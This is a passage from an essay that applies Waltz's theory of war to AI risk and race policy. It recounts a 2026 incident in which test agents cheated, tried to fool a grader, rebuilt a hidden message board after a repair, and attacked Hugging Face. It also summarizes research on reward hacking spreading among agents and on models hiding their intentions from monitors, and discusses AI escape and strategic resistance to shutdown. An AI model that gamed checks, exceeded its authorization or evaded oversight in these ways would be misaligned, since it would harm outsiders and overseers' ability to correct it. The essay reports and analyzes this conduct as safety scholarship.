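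OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

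Many of these agents had exercises that nobody could solve as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, largely to find clues about how the grader worked.

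OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined anyway because they thought it would help their "peers". One agent hesitated because nobody had authorized it to touch a real company's systems, then took another agent's post of the word "GO" as authorization. Others read the message board, concluded that the attack was wrong and refused to join. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

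This account of the agents' motives relies on the reasoning they wrote, which may leave out what caused their behavior. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had. The break-in is not in doubt, since Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

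### Neither misuse nor quite an accident

Misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's staff only wanted to measure what their models could do. They did ask for hacking, but the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw in one practice program. OpenAI describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nothing in METR's report contradicts this.

"Accident" fits better, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack and the company's conduct looks a lot like what Sagan found in the air force. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. On June 27, staff traced an alarm to the agents and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using for messages. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7, but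 the leaders handling the problem had not understood that the agents were communicating. The security team did not detect the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

There was an organizational accident, and a second-image explanation accounts for much of what happened, but it leaves out how the agents responded to the repair. Rebuilding the service erased their message board, and by July 8 they had set up another by a different method. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had no comparable ability to work around a repair.

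This difference gives a practical reason to treat the agents as actors. Asking what they were trying to achieve was more useful for predicting what they would do after the repair than asking which part was likely to fail next, as an engineer can after repairing a machine.

It is less clear that the agents were pursuing goals nobody had given them. OpenAI had told them to solve the exercises, and passing the test was close to that. But it had not told them to pass regardless of the harm to outsiders, and the aim of helping the group came from other agents. The misalignment lay partly in how far the agents took a goal that OpenAI had set.

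### AI goals as a first-image cause

One way to fit misaligned AI into Waltz's scheme is to extend the first image from people to AI systems. The agents' goals would then be an efficient cause of the break-in, as greed is an efficient cause of a bank robbery. The extended image would also cover the agents that refused, because the first image concerns the conduct of individuals, who differ from one another.

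Waltz's pessimists, however, treat human nature as fixed, whereas a model's goals come from training, which its developer can examine and change. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Cheating of this kind and serious cases of unauthorized communication both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

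The agents' goals, a first-image cause, therefore help explain the break-in. Those goals came partly from OpenAI's training, a second-image cause. If racing its rivals left OpenAI less time to fix faulty training tasks, there is a third-image cause too, though neither OpenAI nor METR establishes this.

Training also gives developers a power that Waltz's optimists wanted but never had. An AI company has roughly the control over its own models that Beverly Nichols wanted an educational dictator to have over the world. OpenAI says it now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, and is building exercises to teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions. Unlike the psychologists Waltz criticized, OpenAI does not have to persuade a foreign government to adopt its lessons.

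It is hard to tell whether training has given an AI system the intended goals. Training rewards a system for what it does, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to look honest may give identical answers until they have a chance to cheat.

There is some evidence that AI systems can learn to hide their intentions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Bowen Baker and others, who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalized signs of cheating during training. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

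Waltz's argument about 1910 and 1914 also applies here. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. If the same model behaves so differently in two settings, its goals alone cannot explain the attack, which is the same kind of objection Rousseau made to Hobbes.

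### How cheating spreads among agents

An agent's setting includes other agents, so one could also treat a group of agents as a system with its own pressures. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

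In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's previous work, labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups.

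Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent could see the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. Even a rejected cheat may have shown them how to do it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without any labels. One agent was planted to cheat in every round, and 64 others to be honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents with none. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 percent of the remaining agents were cheating by the last round.

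These results support the general idea behind the third image, that the same actors can behave differently when their relations to one another change. They also suggest why testing one agent at a time may miss a danger. Suppose that an agent has one chance in a thousand of starting something like the attack on Hugging Face. Among 1,200 such agents acting independently, the chance that at least one starts it is

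1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent.

If the others tend to follow, the group's behavior depends heavily on its least restrained member.

But the agents in Vaid's teams copied teammates who cheated, rather than cheating out of the fear that anarchy creates. In the stag hunt, a hunter leaves the stag because he fears that the others will leave him hungry. An agent in these experiments lost nothing when a teammate cheated, and had no need to protect itself. Vaid compares the copying to research on people, who break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval. This is closer to Wendt's cultures of anarchy, in which actors learn from one another how to behave, than to Waltz's argument about fear.

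The agents also worked under an authority, an automatic check that accepted or rejected their work, but it approved the wrong things. One sentence telling agents that code which passed the tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even when they were working alone and had seen no cheating. The problem was less the lack of an authority than the presence of one that rewarded cheating.

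The individual agent's character still mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The ranking of models may depend on the task, since Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Each of Vaid's tasks was a programming problem with one bad test, and the experimenters supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments.

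The agents at Hugging Face are a stranger case for the third image. No authority enforced agreements among them, so they were under anarchy in the technical sense, and they sometimes got in each other's way. One agent complained on the message board that others had ignored its group's requests to pause. Yet many cooperated better than Rousseau's hunters. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information.

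Some of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or believed the grader would reject their work anyway. Nearly all the agents were also copies of the same model. A hunter who knew the other four were copies of himself could better predict whether they would stay at their posts. Waltz assumed that actors under anarchy cannot be sure of one another, and that assumption may be much weaker for large groups of identical AI agents.

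### Humanity and AI as two powers

If AI agents can cooperate with each other, the more dangerous anarchy may be between them and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats AI and humanity as two parties that may fight over resources. The AI systems he considers have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to anticipate an opponent's actions. He follows the realist tradition in looking for structural causes of war, because nobody can say much about the motives of particular leaders in a future conflict.

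Goldstein starts from Fearon's point that two sides can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war, then asks what might prevent one. His first answer is that humans and AI systems may disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI system would be to win a war. There has never been such a war to learn from, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be badly overconfident.

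Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake. If people think they have a 90 percent chance of winning, they expect fighting to get them 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original total. If the AI systems think the odds are even, they expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Together the two sides would demand 112 percent of what is at stake, so no division can satisfy both.

Even if people and AI systems agree on the odds of winning a conflict today, those odds may change. AI systems are likely to become more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps, so people could not rely on a promise that the AI systems might later be strong enough to break. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, much as Czechoslovakia did when it gave up its border fortifications in 1938.

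Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare cities or stop at a river because each expects the other to recognize the same line. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so there may be no obvious line for both sides to respect. He describes the choice as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the enemy will hold back, restraint is the better choice only if

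0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which means that q must be greater than one half.

Two human armies that have fought before may reach that level of confidence, but people seem less likely to reach it with an opponent whose reasoning they do not understand.

Fear could also start the war. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people worry that an AI system will gain power over them, while the system anticipates that they may shut it down. Each side might have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The system could have this reason without hating anyone or valuing its own life, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the system off. Waltz's states similarly need to survive before they can pursue anything else.

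AI systems acting in their own right would be the closest fit between AI and the third image, but that situation does not yet exist. In 2026 there is no anarchy between people and AI systems, because people own the computers and can turn them off. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. It had been slow to notice what the agents were doing, but they had no means of resisting once it acted. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could gain independence by pooling resources and forming something like a government, or could fight a civil war without one. They would have to escape human control before doing either.

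Humanity has also never acted as a single party, so it is odd to treat it as one side in a war. Waltz would expect some states to side with a powerful AI system if they thought it would help them against their rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an escaped AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A war between people and machines might then look more like an ordinary war between alliances, with AI systems on both sides.

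### From anarchy to hierarchy

Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than people. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. Bargaining theory assumes that each side can hurt the other enough to make a deal worthwhile.

Rendall and colleagues write that if one state gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence, it could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy and become the authority above all the others. If the AI escaped human control, the AI might take that position instead.

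Neither outcome is certain. Some analysts think that espionage would quickly erase any country's lead, and Rendall and colleagues stress how hard it is to predict what a superintelligence could do. Still, in a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, whether or not it was superintelligent, would emerge by 2043.

Moving from anarchy toward hierarchy could be more dangerous than anarchy itself. A state that believed a rival would come to rule it permanently would have an extreme form of the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes. It might accept a terrible risk to stop the rival while it still could.

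Once hierarchy was in place, the third image would no longer apply, because it holds that wars occur when nothing prevents them. This would not refute Waltz, who claimed only that wars recur while anarchy lasts. Hierarchy would not guarantee peace or freedom either, which is why neither Augustine nor Kant put his hopes in a world state.

The other two images would matter more. If one state ruled, everyone's safety would depend on how it governed itself, because no other power could restrain it. Under a ruling AI system, safety would depend on the system's goals, and people who had failed to correct those goals in training could correct them later only if the system let them.

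## Remedies, and what happens when only one side improves

Each of the three images implies a remedy for war. If people cause war, they should become better, and if badly governed states cause it, those states should reform. If wars recur because no authority stands above states, the obvious cure is a world government.

Waltz calls each of the three remedies utopian when offered alone (pp. 228–229). A society of perfect Christians would never fight, and an effective world government would end wars between states, but he considers such statements true but trivial. A reformer who blames a single cause has to show both how to bring about the necessary change and that it would be enough. Waltz thinks this double burden explains why such reformers swing so quickly between hope and despair (p. 229).

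Robert Maynard Hutchins of the University of Chicago argued that world government was necessary and therefore possible. Waltz replied that showing the need for an institution does not bring it into existence. He also thought that the more varied a society's members are, the more force it takes to hold them together. In his view, people might die trying to unite the world, or succeed and live "a life worse than death" (p. 228). He considered world government a logically sound remedy that nobody could put into practice (p. 238).

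Separate states have sometimes united by consent. Waltz quotes John Jay's warning in the *Federalist Papers* that if the thirteen American states formed several confederations, the confederations would always be fighting or afraid of fighting (p. 237). The states did form a single union, but they shared a language and had just won a war together. Even so, the union had a civil war about seventy years later.

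### Two warnings

Even if people and states can't be made perfect, one could still improve them as far as possible. Waltz gives two warnings about such partial improvement (p. 233). The first is that when several causes produce an effect, removing one cause may not end the effect permanently. If wars happen both because people are irrational and because states are badly formed, reforming only the states may do little to prevent war. OpenAI's repairs in July 2026, for example, erased the agents' message board but left in place the agents' reasons for using one.

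How far this warning applies depends on how the causes combine. If war needs several causes at once, removing any one of them prevents it, as removing oxygen puts out a fire. Waltz treats anarchy much like a cause of this kind, since he accepts that world government would end international war even if people stayed as they are. His warning is strongest for causes that can replace one another. Alexander Hamilton thought that a king might go to war out of vanity, and a republic because of a foolish assembly or its commercial interests (p. 237), so getting rid of the king would still leave the other two causes.

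The second warning is that working on one cause while neglecting the others can make matters worse. Waltz gives the example of Hitler, who became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace. If only people and states mattered, making one state more peaceful could do no harm to peace. Under anarchy the result also depends on how other states respond, so Waltz thinks no act is good for peace in itself. A major country that became pacifist might help to keep the peace or might hasten the next big war (p. 231).

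There is some direct evidence for his view of Hitler. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. But Hitler had wanted to expand eastward since the 1920s, and British rearmament gave him a reason to hurry. The democracies' restraint probably made him bolder but did not create his aims.

### A careful developer and a careless rival

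AI developers often give a version of the second warning when they argue that if they slow down, somebody less careful will win. An example with invented numbers shows when this argument is right.

Suppose that developers A and B are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful AI, and that only the winner's system matters. A's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. By taking more care, A could cut this to 5 percent, but the delay would reduce its chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent. If b is the risk from B's system, the total risk is

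0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × b if A carries on as before, and

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × b if A takes more care.

| Risk from B's system | Total risk if A carries on | Total risk if A takes more care |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 35% | 27.5% | 29% |

A's system becomes four times as safe in every row. In the last row the world still becomes more dangerous, because B, the more careless developer, now wins four times out of five. Unlike Hitler, B has not changed its behavior.

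The result depends heavily on how much the extra care reduces A's chance of winning. If that chance fell only to 40 percent, care would lower the total risk unless B's system had more than an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. So a developer who uses this argument should be able to say roughly how long a precaution would take, as well as why its rival is so dangerous.

B might also copy A's precautions, especially if A publishes them or customers start to expect them. If both reached 5 percent, the total risk would be 5 percent whoever won. Or B might take fewer risks once A fell behind, since in the 2013 race model a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. In the last row of the table, B's risk would have to fall only from 35 to 33 percent for A's care to be worthwhile. But B might instead see a chance to win for good and become more reckless.

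A also has to guess how dangerous B is, and people tend to think well of their own side. Suppose each developer's system carries a 20 percent risk, but each developer believes the other's carries 35 percent. Each will decide that slowing down would be irresponsible, and the total risk will stay at 20 percent when it could have been 5.

The example also ends when one side wins. In reality, the loser may go on to build its own system, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues list among their moratorium model's omissions. B's carelessness would then matter even if A finished first. This is a reason to work on shared precautions as well as one's own, and Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States do both.

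### The case that a race defeats itself

A rival country's own fear of the consequences might make it careful, even though no world authority can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions that advocates of a US race to superintelligence usually make. One is that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational and well informed, and care above all about survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is a mistake.

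For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it, and the resulting system would have to overcome their nuclear deterrent. But a sudden leap would leave very little time to learn how to control the new system. And if the system could defeat any army, it could presumably defeat its owner's army too.

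Secrecy creates another problem. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the American research, but if China cannot steal it, China may attack the data centers before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid both dangers. China might not realize what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay hidden, but this is unlikely because it needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

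They add that the company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country. A project meant to defend American democracy could therefore make a coup much easier. The same worry applies to a proposal for a single international project to build superintelligence for everyone, since no outside power could restrain it. Waltz had a similar fear of a world government.

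### How much trust a government needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is better when

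10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q), which means that q must be greater than one ninth.

A government that is just 12 percent sure its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too. This is a much easier problem than the one facing Rousseau's five hunters, and it means inspections could miss a lot and still be useful.

The conclusion depends on the invented payoffs. If a leader valued racing alone at 12, he would do better by racing no matter what the rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule out this case by assuming that states want only to survive, which again raises Schweller's objection about a world of all cops and no robbers.

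Another of their examples is less encouraging. A government thinks its superintelligence project has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will build a superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, even though it is 80 percent sure that the rival would hold back too. The two examples differ because the second leaves out the danger that the project will start a war. How much trust a government needs therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. An agreement has to persuade it that its rival is less likely to cheat than racing is to end in disaster.

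Katzke and Futerman also draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may expose a country's military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best when little else depends on a weapon and it is easy to tell apart from civilian technology. On this basis, Katzke and Futerman think that controlling AI in general is hopeless but that a ban on superintelligence might work. Satellites can detect giant data centers, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence.

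The line between superintelligence and other AI may be hard to draw in practice. OpenAI sells general-purpose models to the public and is also working toward superintelligence. An inspector might find the same chips and much the same software in both kinds of work. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that a ban would be harder to verify if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

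### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a government would have to fear a catastrophe before it was willing to pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and use C for how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if losing safely is as good as winning. A third quantity, σ, measures how much luck matters relative to a head start. When σ is small, the faster state nearly always wins.

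For two equally strong states, and with their estimate that racing carries a 15 percent risk, their formulas simplify to these. Each state will pause if the other does when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.3 − 1,

and will pause even if the other races when

C ≥ 0.85 × W × (e^B − 1) / 0.3 − 1,

where B = 0.15/σ, a measure of how much speed a state gains by racing. The formulas give these results:

| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival does | C needed to pause alone |
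|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, speed matters a lot (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters more (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30 percent, speed matters a lot (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a government would join a mutual pause if it thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. That threshold seems low when the catastrophe might be human extinction. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each government would pause only if it expected the other to, so they would need a way to reassure each other.

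These thresholds are low partly because a state that pauses in the model takes full precautions but can still win the race. In the first row, it would beat a racing rival about 18 percent of the time. Under a real moratorium, it would build nothing, so pausing alone would give it no chance of winning and would not prevent a catastrophe caused by its rival. This weakens the case for pausing alone more than the case for a joint pause, which could still suit both governments if they prefer the present situation to a race.

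The cost that matters is the one leaders have in mind, which nobody can observe directly. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the trend has not been steady. Voters' worries also may not change a president's policy. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single actor, while a real government also has to think about the next election.

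### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that can't trust its rival to stop might threaten to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a superpower would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

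Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes threats ranging from cyberattacks on foreign data centers to physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training. A government that expected such an attack would have less to gain from racing ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argues in the plan's favor that each side tries to slow the other down, so both end up slower, whereas in a race both speed up.

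This is the motive for preventive war turned into a standing policy. It needs no authority above states, but according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), both sides must know which activities would cross a red line and be able to detect them. The state making the threat must also have the means and the will to carry it out. And AI projects need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for a foreign government to see what is happening and interfere. A project's security chief would probably not agree to maintain that balance.

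The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points to a further assumption, that the other side can notice dangerous progress in time to stop it. This may hold if AI improves gradually. But according to Katzke and Futerman, a sudden leap is what would make a lead decisive. Such a leap would also leave the least time for sabotage. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

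Even successful sabotage would mostly delay an AI project, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, so a government might have to repeat the sabotage. If it attacked once a year and each attack had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of war within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise disrupt, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

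Iran's nuclear program is a partial precedent. Around 2010 a computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Iran rebuilt and expanded the program, and in June 2025 both countries bombed it. Covert sabotage delayed the program but did not replace force. Unlike the United States and China, though, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

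Two proposals from the research organization RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient, so that the United States does not have to join an all-out race.

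In the moratorium model, W is smaller for a country that can live with losing. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the C needed for a joint pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. A country can also build resilience alone without letting its rival win the race, so Waltz's second warning applies less to resilience than to slowing down. But if superintelligence could overcome every defense, no amount of preparation would make losing safe.

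### Proposals aimed at people and companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Its advice is close to a first-image remedy because it relies on individual employees' decisions. Waltz's second warning applies here, because the companies' systems may become more dangerous if the most careful people leave and less careful people replace them. In the two-developer example, if departures raised both developers' risks from 20 to 25 percent, the total risk would also rise to 25 percent.

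The departures might still do good if they slowed the companies down or persuaded the public to demand stricter laws. A few safety researchers don't have the power that nearly all of OpenAI's employees had over its board in 2023, but they can speak more freely after leaving, as Robinson did.

Laws can change companies without depending on anyone's conscience. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress as of December 4, none yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

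- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

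One aim of the original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

From the point of view of other countries, these bills are second-image reforms, because they would change how the United States governs itself. For American companies, their effect would be closer to that of a world government on states. A careful developer would no longer lose ground to a careless American rival, since both would have to follow the same rules. Chinese developers would remain outside the rules, at least for what they build and sell at home. As in the two-developer example, how much this matters depends on how far a rule would set American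 developers back and how much more dangerous their rivals are. A two-week audit is easier to defend on these grounds than a years-long limit on capabilities.

### Proposals aimed at the race

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

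This is a third-image diagnosis, but no authority would enforce the remedy, much as none enforced the agreement among Rousseau's hunters. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words.

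Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at its tasks without making it better at predicting text. It can also reward cheating, as it did with the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, so limiting perplexity alone might encourage a riskier method.

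Kaplan objects more to the measure than to the idea of limits. A leading competitor published its figures within days, which is a modest sign that companies can cooperate without a government forcing them to. But a company gives up little by publishing a score, compared with stopping work on a model that might beat everyone else's.

Governments have also tried voluntary agreements. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help the signers avoid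 repeating one another's accidents, even if others do not take part.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of the current proposals, this comes closest to the remedy that the third image implies, though it falls far short of world government. Independent inspectors could give each country better evidence about what others were doing, and in a trust dilemma that might be enough. But they could not force a great power to stop. The United States and China can each veto any UN Security Council attempt to punish them, so they would obey the framework only as long as they thought it served them.
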